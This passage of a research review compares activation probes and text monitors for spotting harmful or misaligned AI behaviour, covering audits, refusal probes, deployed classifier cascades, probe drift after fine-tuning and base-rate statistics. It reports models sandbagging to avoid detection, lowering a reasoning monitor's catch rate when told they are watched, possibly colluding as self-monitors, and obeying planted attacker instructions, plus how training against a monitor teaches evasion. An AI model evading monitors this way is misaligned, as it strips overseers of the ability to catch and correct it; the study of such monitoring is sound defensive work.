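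The plain probe was a rather weak baseline because it used only one token, while the features came from the whole text. Tillman and Mossing tried max-pooling and averaging the raw activations, but neither closed the gap. They didn't try an attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token. Attention probes were among the best in McKenzie and colleagues' work, and both Kantamneni and colleagues and Smith and colleagues found them helpful.

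For a given accuracy on familiar text, feature classifiers also did worse than plain probes in two of four tests on unfamiliar text, such as training on English and testing on other languages. A simpler technique, the "prompted probe", was more robust. The researchers added a question to the end of the text, such as whether it contained violence, and trained a plain probe on the activations that followed. This technique needed the fewest labelled examples, but the model has to process the text again with the question attached.

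Combining the prompted probe with the model's own yes-or-no answer worked no better than using the better of the two alone. This result counts against the idea that different signals usually complement each other. Both signals came from the same model considering the same question, so they probably shared most of their mistakes.

Tillman and Mossing didn't include a fine-tuned text monitor in the comparison, though they mention that a much smaller moderation model, fine-tuned on a larger and different dataset, matched or slightly beat their best methods for harassment and violence. They also didn't let the prompted model reason before answering. The most interesting result is therefore on factual questions, where every kind of probe did much better than asking the model whether its answer was correct. A text monitor can't easily work out from the question and answer whether GPT-4o will get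 an obscure fact right, because that depends on what GPT-4o has learned.

### The audit of four settings

Gao's audit is the most careful test of added value so far. It compared a text monitor, an activation probe and a joint monitor in each of four settings. Gao used separate calibration cases to choose thresholds meant to keep the FPR at or below 5% or 10% with 95% confidence. The table shows the results on the test cases, with the actual FPR in brackets.

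| Outcome | Monitor | AUROC | TPR at 5% budget | TPR at 10% budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes input | Text | 0.940 | 38% (0.3%) | 67% (5.0%) |
| | Activations | 0.945 | 50% (1.0%) | 65% (2.0%) |
| | Joint | 0.957 | 64% (0.7%) | 74% (2.3%) |
| Refusal | Text | 0.899 | 61% (4.7%) | 74% (11.8%) |
| | Activations | 0.934 | 72% (1.8%) | 78% (8.7%) |
| | Joint | 0.935 | 72% (2.4%) | 78% (9.1%) |
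| Attacker's instructions carried out (AgentDojo) | Text | 0.786 | 5% (2.7%) | 58% (20.0%) |
| | Activations | 0.803 | 5% (0%) | 53% (18.7%) |
| | Joint | 0.799 | 3% (0%) | 58% (20.0%) |
| Task failure (ST-WebAgentBench) | Text | 0.850 | no threshold | no threshold |
| | Activations | 0.874 | no threshold | no threshold |
| | Joint | 0.871 | no threshold | no threshold |

**High-stakes inputs.** Adding activations raised the TPR from 38% to 64% at the 5% budget, a gain of 26 percentage points (95% interval 15 to 43). At the 10% budget the gain was 8 points (−2 to 22). The 26-point gain is hard to trust because Gao had only 69 harmless calibration inputs, so the 5% threshold had to be the highest score among them, which is partly luck. The text monitor's threshold was so strict that its actual FPR was only 0.3%. The interval treats the thresholds as fixed, so it doesn't account for this luck.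 The results at the 10% budget are probably more reliable, and they still favour the joint monitor, which caught more high-stakes inputs than the text monitor with less than half as many false alarms.

The text monitor in this setting used only word statistics, so Gao's result supports adding a probe to a simple word-based monitor. It doesn't show what the probe would add to a language model that reads the same input. McKenzie and colleagues, whose data Gao used, found that a good language model outperformed their probes at a 1% false positive rate.

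For refusals, the text monitor was stronger because it also used forecasts from Qwen-14B, a language model several times larger than the monitored Llama-3.2-3B. Adding activations still raised the TPR by 11 points at the 5% budget (interval 8 to 14). On the 762 test requests that were not also in the training data, the gain was 8 points (interval 5 to 12).

At the 5% budget, the probe alone caught as many refusals as the joint monitor, so adding the text monitor did not help. This makes sense if the probe detects the monitored model's own decision. Qwen-14B had the same request but had to predict how a different model would respond.

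Before analysing these thresholds, Gao decided that an alarm policy would need a TPR of at least 80% at both budgets to count as useful. The monitors fell short of this for both high-stakes inputs and refusals. Gao doesn't present 80% as a universal standard, and an operator might still find a monitor with a TPR of 72% useful. Both analyses were retrospective, since researchers had already looked at earlier results on these benchmarks.

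In the prospective AgentDojo test, Gao fixed the monitors and thresholds before generating any test behaviour. The monitored agent, Qwen2.5-7B, made ten attempts at each case, and the monitors scored each attempt before the agent could act on the attacker's planted instructions. Before the test, cross-validation on the training cases had suggested that adding activations wouldn't help, with an AUROC of 0.902 for the text monitor and 0.888 for the joint text-and-activation monitor.

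The test data included 38 cases in which the agent carried out the attacker's instructions at least once and 75 in which it behaved safely at least once, with 31 cases in both groups. At the 5% false-alarm budget, the text monitor caught two of the 38 and the joint monitor caught one. At the 10% budget, they caught the same 22, but each also raised a false alarm in 15 of the 75 safe cases, twice the budgeted rate.

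A variant that averaged activations over the whole request had the best AUROC of any monitor on AgentDojo, 0.92, but caught none of the 38 cases at the 5% budget. Its AUROC measured how well it ranked individual attempts, whereas the alarm policy depended on the highest score among a case's attempts. Detection was also difficult because, in 31 of the 38 cases, the agent carried out the attacker's instructions in some attempts and not in others, even though it had often read much the same text. Much of the outcome was probably still undecided when the monitors gave their scores.

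This test doesn't show that activations can't help predict attacks on agents. It had only 38 harmful cases, two short of the minimum Gao had set in advance. The results also changed a lot with the number of attempts. When Gao used only one of the ten attempts per case and recalibrated, the text monitor's TPR at the 10% budget ranged from 5% to 94%, depending on which attempt was used. At the 5% budget, every correct alarm came from tasks in Slack, the workplace messaging application. The text monitor's FPR on those tasks was 14%, compared with 2.7% overall.

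In ST-WebAgentBench, the agent used a web browser to work in SuiteCRM, a program for managing customer records, and the monitors predicted whether it would fail its task. Only 23 independent harmless task templates were available for calibration, too few to certify a threshold at either budget, so the monitors raised no alarms. Reporting this as a 0% FPR would be technically correct but misleading. The joint monitor's AUROC was 0.021 higher than the text monitor's, with an interval from −0.010 to 0.057, so there was no clear gain in ranking either.

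Gao also ran an exploratory experiment on refusals, training the activation monitor to maximise the partial AUROC up to an FPR of 10% rather than to rank all requests well. The full AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% budget the TPR rose from 78% to 81% and the actual FPR fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. A developer who chose between the two monitors by full AUROC would have picked the worse one for this budget. The method isn't proven, since Gao had already seen the test results. A separate version aimed at the 5% budget lowered the TPR from 72% to 57%.

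### Does the probe read harm or the decision to refuse?

Mishra and colleagues looked more closely at what a successful probe reads. They started from Latent Guard, a monitor that Zhao and colleagues (2025) designed to recognise harmful requests even when the model is willing to answer them. It compares a request's activations with the average activations for known harmful and harmless requests:

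score = average over layers of [cos(h, μ₊) − cos(h, μ₋)]

Here h is the list of activations at one token, μ₊ and μ₋ are the average activations for harmful and harmless requests, and cos measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction.

The information in the model's internal state depends on the token at which it is measured. At the end of the request, the model has processed the full text but is not yet about to reply. A few formatting tokens later, just before the reply, its state must also contain the information that determines the first word. Zhao and colleagues reported that the state represents harmfulness at the end of the request and refusal just before the reply.

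Mishra and colleagues tested 38 combinations of probe design, position and training set on 15 open models. The test set contained 1,712 harmful requests reworded to look harmless and 536 harmless requests reworded to look harmful. Some harmful requests used slang or a persuasive justification, while some harmless ones used alarming language, such as a request for a plan to "assassinate procrastination". The table shows medians across the 15 models, with every monitor set to the same false-alarm rate as the model's own refusals.

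| Monitor | AUROC | Harmful requests caught |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own refusal | – | 32% |
| Word statistics | 0.75 | 24% |
| Sentence embeddings, logistic regression | 0.79 | 33% |
| Sentence embeddings, small neural network | 0.81 | 35% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.81 | 40% |
| Latent Guard, end of request | 0.65 | 24% |
| Linear probe, end of request | 0.81 | 32% |
| Small neural network probe, end of request | 0.81 | 36% |
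| Latent Guard, just before the reply | 0.78 | 44% |

A sentence embedding is a list of numbers that a small, separate language model produces to summarise a text. Llama Guard 3 is an independently trained safety classifier with 8 billion parameters. The comparison is unusually fair because the first three text monitors and the probes at the end of the request had the same 2,000 training examples per class, and the researchers used the same kinds of classifier on embeddings as on activations. These probes did about as well as the embeddings and, overall, no better than the model's own refusals.

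Latent Guard did better just before the reply, even with the original recipe's 100 training examples per class. It caught more harmful requests than the refusals did in 12 models and fewer in none. (The median gain within a model was 7 percentage points, which is smaller than the difference between the two medians in the table.)

To find out what it was reading, the researchers took pairs of models, A and B, and looked only at requests that one refused and the other answered. They then calculated

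Π = π_A + π_B − 1

where π_A is the AUROC of A's probe for predicting A's own refusals on those requests, and π_B is the same for B. If both probes respond only to the request, they rank the requests in the same order. But A refuses exactly the ones that B answers, so if π_A is 0.7, π_B must be 0.3, and Π is 0. A positive Π means that each probe follows its own model. For Latent Guard, Π was 0.05 at the end of the request and 0.42 just before the reply. For comparison, it was 0.49 for a direct measure of the decision, the probability that the model would start its reply with a typical refusal word.

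The same pattern appeared across all 38 combinations. Those with a Π of at least 0.25 had a median gain over the refusals of 4 to 10 points, and the rest gained at most 3. Training on more labels also made some probes worse. A linear probe applied just before the reply gained 8 points over the refusals when trained on 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples, but lost 2.5 when trained on 2,000 of each. The extra labels seem to have made the probe rely less on the refusal decision, which was the more useful signal. If the probe had been learning to recognise harm, more labels should have helped.

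A probe that reads the model's decision can outperform the decision itself. One reason is that the probe gives a graded score, so it can pick out requests that the model nearly refused. Part of the probe's gain also comes from correcting labelling errors. The researchers counted a reply as a refusal only if it contained a phrase from a fixed list, which misses many refusals. When one model was asked for statistics to support a stereotype, it replied that there was no credible evidence for it, and the researchers' method counted this as an answer. In an audit of 135 replies to harmful requests that had been counted as answers, only 13 gave harmful help.

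These findings fit the audit's results on refusals and those of Chan and colleagues. In both cases the outcome was the model's own decision, so a probe that detected the decision was what the task required. The same probe would be a poor independent check on the model, because an argument that persuades the model to comply will usually also lower the probe's score.

Probes at the end of the request only clearly outperformed the text classifiers on harmful requests that came with a persuasive justification. On these requests, the AUROC of the linear probe trained on 2,000 examples per class was 0.11 higher than that of logistic regression on embeddings, and it was higher in all 15 models. The models themselves refused only 5% of these requests. When the threshold was set using only alarming but harmless requests, the same probe caught 47 percentage points more harmful requests than the models'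 refusals did, but it also flagged 59% of harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak (an attempt to trick a model into breaking its rules), while the models refused 4% of them.

The study's title is also broader than its evidence, because the study compares each probe with the model's refusals as alternatives, whereas an operator would normally have both. A probe that catches no more harmful requests than the model refuses could still add a lot if it catches different ones, and the results for persuasive requests suggest that some probes do. Testing whether a probe adds to refusals would require a joint monitor like Gao's. The study also leaves out attention probes and models with more than 32 billion parameters, and its thresholds depend on only about 24 flagged harmless requests per model.

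### Whether the original run matters

A probe may outperform a text monitor either because the original computation contains useful information that the text monitor missed, or simply because the monitored model is good at interpreting its own transcripts. *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (Oldfield, Im and colleagues, 2026) separates these possibilities. It responds partly to other recent studies, which found that predictors using activations did not consistently outperform those using text alone.

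The researchers asked each model a question with two possible answers, once neutrally and once with a hint or planted instruction that favoured one answer. In one task, the model judged whether the writer of an anecdote was in the wrong, and the user hinted at an answer. In the other, the model decided whether to accept a proposed code change that contained an instruction to accept it. The researchers gave the monitor only the runs in which the model gave the favoured answer, and used it to predict whether the model would have answered differently without the hint or instruction.

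The monitor was a small set of extra weights that the researchers switched on after the model had answered. It could use activations across layers and tokens from the whole interaction. The researchers then trained identical monitors on altered versions of each transcript, which the same model processed from scratch. All the monitors had to predict what had happened in the original run.

| What the monitor could use | AUROC, range over four models |
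|---|---|
| Activations from the original run | 0.96–0.98 |
| The same conversation with an added system prompt | 0.95–0.97 |
| The same text pasted into a single message | 0.95–0.97 |
| A paraphrase of the conversation | 0.87–0.91 |
| Only the model's preference between the two answers | 0.92–0.96 |

The original run had a small advantage over the best altered version, at most 0.014, that was consistent across models. Average precision rose by somewhat more, 0.01 to 0.04. But most of the monitor's success didn't depend on the original activations, so an operator who has stored only the text could run it through the model again and recover nearly all of the benefit on tasks like these.

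This comparison has the most evenly matched monitors of any here, with the same model, design and training in each condition. To check that their monitor could detect a purely internal signal, the researchers also added a random pattern to the model's activations that left no trace in the text the monitor was given. The monitor learned to distinguish whether the pattern had been added with a positive or negative sign, so an inability to read activations doesn't explain why the advantage in the original run was small.

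The paraphrases did noticeably worse, so the exact wording matters. The original run was also more useful for requests where paraphrasing changed the model's behaviour. These may be the cases in which a small detail of the text changes the model's decision, and they would be easy to miss in an average.

The last row of the table covers the model's preference, which is the difference between the scores it gives to the two answers. A probe that has only beaten a text monitor might still be no better than this number, which needs no complicated monitor. Long agent runs have no equally simple measure, because the harm can't be reduced to a choice between two words.

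### What staged misbehaviour leaves out

In nearly all these experiments, the researchers prompted the bad behaviour with a harmful request, a planted instruction or a hint, which a good text monitor could find in the text. In the AISI incident, by contrast, nobody had asked the agents to use invented identities to pressure a software maintainer. Text monitors may do worse without such a cue, in which case a probe could add more. But a probe trained on staged cases may also have learned to recognise the cue, and would then do just as badly without it.

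The models also had no particular reason to hide anything from a monitor. Tillman and Mossing point out that a model monitoring its own outputs could have an incentive to label unsafe ones as safe, and that a monitoring question might trigger this behaviour. A plain probe avoids that trigger because it uses no monitoring question. Tillman and Mossing's good results with prompted probes suggest that such collusion wasn't a problem in their tests, but they note that nobody had yet tested these methods on a model under strong pressure to collude.

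Whether activations can expose hidden intentions is therefore still largely untested. Testing this is difficult because researchers need labelled examples of hidden intentions. They can train a model to have a secret goal, but the probe may then only learn to recognise the effects of that training. They can also wait for a model to do something harmful after a long stretch of innocent-looking text, and check whether the probe would have given a warning. This second approach takes its labels from behaviour, as the third view requires, but such cases are rare.

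The allowed false-alarm rates are also far too high for harms as rare as those in the running example. The lowest rate McKenzie and colleagues report is 1%, and most of the test sets are too small to measure a rate of 0.1% with any precision. A probe that adds ten points at a 5% false-alarm rate could add more or nothing at 0.1%.

The choice of test requests can decide the result. On ordinary held-out requests, every activation monitor that Mishra and colleagues tested had an AUROC of at least 0.998, and even word statistics reached 0.96 to 0.98. Differences of practical importance appeared only after the requests were reworded. The researchers also set the threshold on the ordinary harmless requests and applied it to the reworded requests. At that threshold, the linear probe trained on 2,000 examples per class flagged 72% of the persuasive harmful requests that the models had answered, but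 it also flagged 35% of the harmless reworded requests.

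## Performance in deployed systems and after change

Developers of large commercial models have begun to publish results for monitors that score real traffic. Some results use stricter false-alarm limits than the laboratory comparisons, and some cover changes that a fixed test set leaves out. But the developers are evaluating their own systems, largely on private data. Most of this work also concerns misuse, in which a user asks for something harmful, rather than misbehaviour by the model. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that developers don't disclose what share of their internal agents' activity they monitor, and suggests that outside evaluators check both coverage and accuracy. Coverage matters as much as the TPR because a monitor that catches 75% of the harmful runs it reads, but reads only 40% of all runs, will catch about 30% of the harmful runs overall.

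### From short prompts to very long ones

Google DeepMind's probes are designed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in Gemini's input. Kramár and colleagues wanted probes that would work on prompts of up to a million tokens without being trained on any, because training on long prompts cost 22 times as much. To make long test prompts, they attached whole code repositories to short harmful and harmless requests. The resulting harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

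They also made the training, validation and test data differ more than a random split would. The ordinary traffic used for training came from one Google product. Validation and test traffic came from another, with only non-coding prompts in the validation set and only coding prompts in the test set. No prompt appeared in more than one set. The researchers chose each probe's threshold on short validation prompts, so testing on long prompts evaluated the threshold as well as the probe's ranking of prompts.

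| Monitor | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, long prompts in training | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Probe using the highest-scoring ten-token window | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Probe using the highest-scoring single tokens | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, given a monitoring prompt | 6.1% | 0.7% |

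The averaging probe missed almost all harmful prompts because the code diluted the request's effect on the average score. Taking the highest-scoring tokens fixes this but gives a harmless prompt hundreds of thousands of chances to produce one high score, and a larger version of that probe flagged 82% of harmless long prompts. The ten-token window is a compromise between the two methods, and the researchers selected that probe for further experiments.

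The fix for input length didn't solve the problems caused by other changes in the input. The selected probe missed 26% of attacks spread over several conversation turns, compared with 14% for Flash. At a false positive rate (FPR) of about 1%, the operator in the running example would also get about 10,000 false alarms a month.

The researchers set the thresholds by minimising a weighted error in which a percentage point of false alarms on ordinary prompts counted ten times as much as a percentage point of missed attacks. Because the weights apply to rates rather than counts, at the operator's base rate of 1 in 10,000 this still means accepting about 1,000 false alarms for each extra attack caught.

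In the cascade, the probe decides the cases with very high or very low scores and passes the rest to the language model, Flash. With about 8% of cases passed on, the cascade had a lower weighted error than either monitor alone. Even a cascade that cost about a fiftieth as much as Flash was slightly more accurate than Flash, but the error bars were wide and overlapped for most of the settings tested. The researchers also drew the curve from the test data, so its best point probably slightly overstates the cascade's performance. The evidence that the probe makes monitoring cheaper is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it makes monitoring more accurate.

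### A probe added to a text classifier at a 0.1% refusal rate

Anthropic uses classifiers to block answers that would help someone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested a linear probe, which reads every layer of Claude Sonnet 4, against two text classifiers. The small one is a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5, and the extra-small one is about a third of its size.

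The test data was about 7,000 exchanges in which people hired to test the system tried to obtain such answers. None of these people had contributed to the training data. The researchers set every monitor's threshold to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a tenth of the lowest false-alarm rate in most laboratory comparisons. At that threshold, the probe let through fewer harmful answers than the extra-small classifier and almost matched the small one. Although the overall refusal rates were equal, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests.

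They then averaged pairs of monitors on the logit scale:

combined logit = α · (first logit) + (1 − α) · (second logit)

The probe and the small classifier together let through the fewest harmful answers, clearly fewer than either alone. The researchers chose the weight α on the test set, which normally favours the combination, but equal weights did almost as well, so this probably made little difference.

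Averaging noisy scores often helps whatever their source, which could explain some of the gain from adding the probe. The two text classifiers partly test this. Averaging their scores gave only a modest improvement, and those scores were more closely correlated with each other than the probe's were with the small classifier's. This is some of the best evidence that a probe can improve on a capable text monitor at a low false-alarm rate, but it isn't conclusive because the probe was also a better monitor than the extra-small classifier it replaced in the pair. A second text classifier as accurate as the probe would be a fairer control.

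Anthropic's final system screens every exchange with the probe, sends suspicious ones to the small classifier, and combines the two scores with weights of 0.55 and 0.45. From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, the company ran it as a shadow deployment, in which a monitor scores real traffic without acting on it. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05%.

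This took about an eighth as much compute as the previous cascade, which screened with the extra-small classifier. Most of the saving came from the probe needing almost no compute, and less from its passing on fewer cases. By the published figures, the old screen accounted for about 77% of the previous cascade's compute. The other 23% went to the second stage, which read about 10% of traffic. With the probe, the second stage reads 5.5% of traffic, which takes 23% × 0.55, or about 13% (an eighth) of the original compute.

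The evidence on accuracy in deployed systems is weaker. Cunningham and colleagues contrast the 0.05% flag rate with 0.38% for a system described in an earlier paper, but in their own comparison the previous cascade's rate is 0.036%. None of these figures is a false positive rate, because nobody reports how many of the flagged exchanges were harmful.

Testers trying to defeat the final system found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts, compared with five in 569,000 for the previous cascade. If the attempts were independent and the two systems equally robust, testers would have about a 48% chance of finding one or none in 198,000 attempts. At the rate for the system two generations before the cascade, 13 in 695,000, the chance would be about 12%. The final system may well be the most robust of the three, but these counts are too small to establish it.

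### Four kinds of change

A monitor can start to fail for several different reasons, and each needs a different remedy.

| What changes | Example | Effect on the monitor | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Customers run fewer hacking tests | PPV and calibration change, but TPR and FPR stay the same | Correct the level of the stated risks |
| Inputs | Prompts become much longer | TPR and FPR can both change | Reset the threshold, and train on more varied cases |
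| Link between signal and harm | Harmful runs stop containing an incriminating plan | The score ranks runs less well | Find new harmful cases and refit, or use another signal |
| Monitored model | The operator installs a new release | A probe reads different numbers | Realign or retrain the probe |

The first row applies only if harmful runs still look like earlier harmful runs, and harmless ones like earlier harmless ones.

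Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic set two earlier systems to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations, but they refused only 0.073% and 0.038% of real traffic. One system thus refused nearly twice as much real traffic as the other, despite their equal rates on WildChat. Rates can also be higher than planned, as when Gao's AgentDojo thresholds produced about twice the budgeted false alarms.

A signal can stop predicting harm well even if the inputs look familiar. Suppose agents used to write "I will avoid the logs" mainly when they were hiding something, but a software update has since added an instruction to avoid the logs to save disk space. The phrase is still as easy to detect, but it is no longer a good predictor of harm.

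An operator can't tell from the number of alarms alone whether the base rate or the FPR has changed. Suppose the baseline's alarms at the tighter threshold double in a month, from 1,030 to 2,060. If only the base rate had changed, the extra 1,030 alarms would all be correct, and at a TPR of 30% they would require about 3,400 additional harmful runs, a 35-fold rise. A rise in the FPR from 0.1% to 0.2% would also explain the extra alarms and is far more likely. Reviewers could distinguish the two explanations by checking a few dozen of the alarms, since about half would be real if only the base rate had changed, compared with about one in 70 if only the FPR had.

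A new release can bring all four changes at once.

### Probes frozen while the model changes

Operators also alter a model between releases, often without intending any change that a monitor would notice. Quantization stores the model's weights with fewer bits, which makes the model cheaper to run. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is an inexpensive form of fine-tuning that leaves a weight matrix W unchanged and adds a correction:

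W′ = W + BA

Training adjusts only B and A, two thin matrices that together contain far fewer numbers than W. The operator can keep the correction separate or merge it permanently into W. QLoRA trains the same kind of correction on top of a quantized model.

In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained linear probes at six layers of two open models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, to detect harmful prompts, high-stakes situations, personal information, and unsafe requests among similar safe ones. Duan then froze the probes, updated the models in up to 12 ways, and retested the probes on the same held-out prompts. This gave 2,520 combinations of model, probe task, update, layer and training sample.

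| Update | Combinations | AUROC fell by 0.05 or more | AUROC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization | 840 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA, kept separate | 720 | 43% | 14% |
| LoRA, merged | 720 | 43% | 14% |
| QLoRA | 240 | 54% | 14% |

Quantization is designed to preserve the model's outputs, and it apparently preserves most of the internal representations too. Fine-tuning is not designed to preserve outputs. Separate and merged LoRA adapters affected almost exactly the same probes, as expected, because the two forms are mathematically equivalent.

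These percentages describe Duan's grid, not the chance that an operator's next update will break a probe. The combinations are far from independent, because the grid covers only two models and five near-copies of each probe. QLoRA's higher figure also isn't directly comparable with LoRA's, because Duan tested QLoRA only with safety training, while the LoRA figure averages over three kinds of training.

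The task mattered about as much as the update. AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 57% of combinations for personal information but in only 8% for unsafe requests. A small fall in AUROC could come with a large loss of detection at a low FPR. The median fall in AUROC for the high-stakes probes was only 0.014, but their median TPR at a 1% FPR fell by 12 percentage points. That 12-point figure is a rough estimate, because each task had at most about 150 harmless test prompts, and a 1% FPR therefore allows only one or two false alarms. An operator who checked only AUROC would still probably have left most of those probes in service.

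The information usually remained in the activations. Probes retrained on the updated models recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC, so the fine-tuning had mostly changed where the model represents the information. Duan therefore tried a cheaper repair, called label-free realignment. The operator runs the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models and fits a map A that turns the new activations x′ into approximately the old ones. The frozen probe h then scores h(Ax′). (This A is unrelated to the one in the LoRA formula.)

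In a separate test of 216 combinations, 105 needed no repair and realignment repaired the other 111. The criterion was lenient, requiring recovery of only half the lost AUROC, but the typical recovery was nearly complete. Realigned probes for personal information had AUROCs of 0.853 to 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update. The repair failed when Duan shuffled the pairs of old and new activations, as expected if the map depends on matching them correctly.

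All of this concerns modest updates to small models. An operator who moves to a new generation of model, with different training and perhaps a different number of layers, can't assume that a simple map will work. OpenAI trains and tunes its activation classifiers separately for each model because activation patterns differ between models, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

### When the written reasoning reveals less

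Text monitors are easier to carry over to a new model, but the text can become less informative. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (3 September 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that monitors were less able to infer what the model had done from what they could read.

OpenAI tested a monitor that read the written reasoning, the actions or both. On average across the company's ordinary tests, the monitor did worse on Astra than on Sol when it read only the reasoning, and generally also when it read both. It did better on Astra than on Sol when it read only the actions. The main cause was that Astra writes less reasoning, and sometimes almost none. When OpenAI compared reasoning of similar length, much of the gap disappeared, though it remained in two of the tests.

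Astra can also control its reasoning much better than Sol can. In cases with 750 to 1,250 tokens of reasoning, Astra followed instructions about how to write that reasoning, such as avoiding certain words, 61% of the time, and Sol 16%. In a test where OpenAI told the models to answer questions badly on purpose and avoid detection, a monitor that read the reasoning caught fewer than 11% of Astra's deliberate errors but nearly all of Sol's.

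OpenAI stresses that its evidence of evasion comes largely from tests that instruct the model to evade. These tests measure the model's ability to evade rather than how often it does so. Yet in one test, merely telling Astra that a monitor was reading its reasoning lowered that monitor's TPR substantially from 100%. A monitor that also read the model's actions still caught every case, because the actions made its behaviour obvious.

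These changes complicate a comparison between releases. OpenAI had Astra and Sol each redo the final turn of 54,218 past coding tasks, with simulated tools, and ran its misalignment monitor over the results. The monitor raised 34 flags for serious misbehaviour on Astra's turns and 73 on Sol's. The difference is too large to be chance, but a flag count depends on the monitor's TPR as well as on the model's behaviour. If both models had misbehaved equally often, a monitor that caught half as much of Astra's misbehaviour as of Sol's would have produced roughly these counts. Serious misbehaviour covers acts such as deleting data or disabling monitoring, which tend to be visible in tool calls, so the improvement is probably at least partly real, but its size is much less certain.

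A weaker baseline can also make a probe look more valuable. If a new model writes less reasoning, the text monitor will catch less and the probe may add more, even if the probe itself has not improved. Developers should report the results of both monitors for each release, not only the difference.

### Testing in time order

A random split of past runs puts runs from every release into both training and test sets. It measures how well a monitor works when nothing changes. To find out how it will do on the next release, developers can repeat the past in order:

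1. Fit the baseline and the extended monitor on runs from the earlier releases, including their joint weights and thresholds.
2. Freeze everything.
3. Score the runs of the next release and compare the two monitors on them.
4. Add those runs to the training data, refit both monitors and move on to the release after that.

Fitting can use only labels that existed on the freeze date. Anthropic, for example, first described its incidents as closer to operational failures and later as misalignment. A monitor fitted with the later labels would benefit from a judgement nobody had made at the time. The test, however, should use the best labels available now.

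When a new model arrives, developers also have to decide whether to leave a probe alone, realign it or retrain it, and the test should follow what the operator will do. Retraining requires activations from the new model before it has produced much real traffic. Developers can get these by running old labelled transcripts through the new model. Oldfield and colleagues recovered most of a monitor's performance by reprocessing saved text, but they used the same model that had produced it. The text monitor should have the same chance to adapt as the probe.

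Suppose the operator froze both monitors after release A and then made three more releases, each with a million runs, 100 of them harmful. The numbers are invented, and catching a harmful run is again worth 200 reviews.

| Release | Baseline: caught, false alarms | Probe added: caught, false alarms | Net catches, baseline | Net catches, probe added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 30, 1,000 | 44, 1,000 | 25 | 39 |
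| C | 29, 1,200 | 36, 1,800 | 23 | 27 |
| D | 31, 1,000 | 30, 3,400 | 26 | 13 |
| All three | 90, 3,200 | 110, 6,200 | 74 | 79 |

The separate rows show that the probe's benefit disappeared and that by release D the operator was better off without it, even though the probe looks worth having in the pooled row. Much of the loss comes from false alarms, which a test that reset the FPR to 0.1% for each release would have missed.

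The number of releases also limits what developers can conclude. Thousands of runs from one release provide little evidence about the next, so the useful sample size is closer to the number of releases than the number of runs. If the extended monitor did better in each of five releases, the exact test used earlier would still give a p-value of 0.06.

### Five harmful cases a month

Most specific harms will be rarer than the 100 a month in the running example. Suppose an operator expects five. If harmful cases occur independently at a constant rate λ per month, the chance of exactly k is

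P(k) = e^(−λ) · λᵏ / k!

With λ = 5, about 3% of months will have ten or more cases even if nothing has changed. Over a year, the chance of at least one such month is about 32%. Real cases often cluster, which makes high counts more common. An operator who investigated only months with ten or more cases would also miss many real changes. If the true rate doubled to ten, the first month would reach ten cases only 54% of the time.

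A monitor's deterioration is even harder to notice, because the operator sees mostly the cases the monitor catches. With an average of five harmful cases a month and a TPR of 60%, the operator should expect three catches a month. If the TPR fell to 30%, the expected number would be 1.5. The operator would then see one catch or none in 56% of months, but would also see this in 20% of months if the TPR were still 60%.

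Six months of data would be more useful, with 18 catches expected from a healthy monitor and nine from the deteriorated one. If the operator raised the alarm at ten catches or fewer, they would detect the deterioration about 71% of the time, with a 3% chance of a false warning. By then, the company might have replaced the model. A fall in catches could also mean that the model had become safer. The operator could distinguish a worse monitor from a safer model only by checking a random sample of unflagged runs, and at this base rate the sample would have to be very large.

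Comparing two monitors on one month's cases is hopeless. The exact test needs at least six disagreements, and there are only five harmful runs.

The rarest misbehaviour may have no real cases at all. OpenAI grades possible misbehaviour from 0 to 4, and the top grade is for actions that form part of a broader misaligned plan. That grade has so far appeared only in false positives and in synthetic cases that the company uses to check its monitor, which means nobody can calculate the monitor's TPR for such plans in real use.

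The operator does have plenty of harmless runs. With a million a month, a rise in the FPR from 0.1% to 0.15% means about 500 extra false alarms a month, which would be obvious within days. The operator can also run past harmful transcripts through each new model and check the probe's scores. If the scores drop, the probe needs repair. If they hold up, the probe still works on old forms of harm but could be missing new ones.

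### Recalibration after a change

Recalibration can correct a monitor's predicted risks if the monitor still ranks runs well, but it can't fix a probe that no longer detects harm. If only the base rate has changed, adding one constant on the logit scale is enough. Fitting the calibration slope as well requires more harmful cases.

A few cases are too few to estimate even the constant precisely. If an operator counts five harmful runs in a month, the 95% interval for the underlying rate is about 1.6 to 11.7 per month. Refitting the constant to each month's count would mostly track chance variation. If the next month had ten cases, refitting would double every stated risk, even if the underlying rate had not changed.

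One remedy is to combine the new month with earlier ones. If the previous 12 months contained 60 cases and the new one has ten, the combined estimate is 70/13, or about 5.4 a month. The combined estimate is much steadier, but if the rate has doubled, it will be far too low for months. The operator can give recent months more weight when there is a known reason for a change, such as a new release.

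Thresholds are easier to reset because they depend on harmless runs. Under the rule described earlier, about 3,000 independent harmless runs of the new model are enough to certify an FPR of 0.1% with 95% confidence. An operator could collect these within hours of a release and reset the threshold long before collecting enough harmful cases to refit anything else.

In a comparison, both monitors should go through the same recalibration after each release.

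### Training against the monitor

The changes described so far are not directed at the monitor. A developer can cause a worse change by using the monitor's score to train the model, for instance by lowering the reward whenever the score is high. The model can then earn more reward by behaving better, but it can earn just as much by doing the same harmful things in a way that scores lower.

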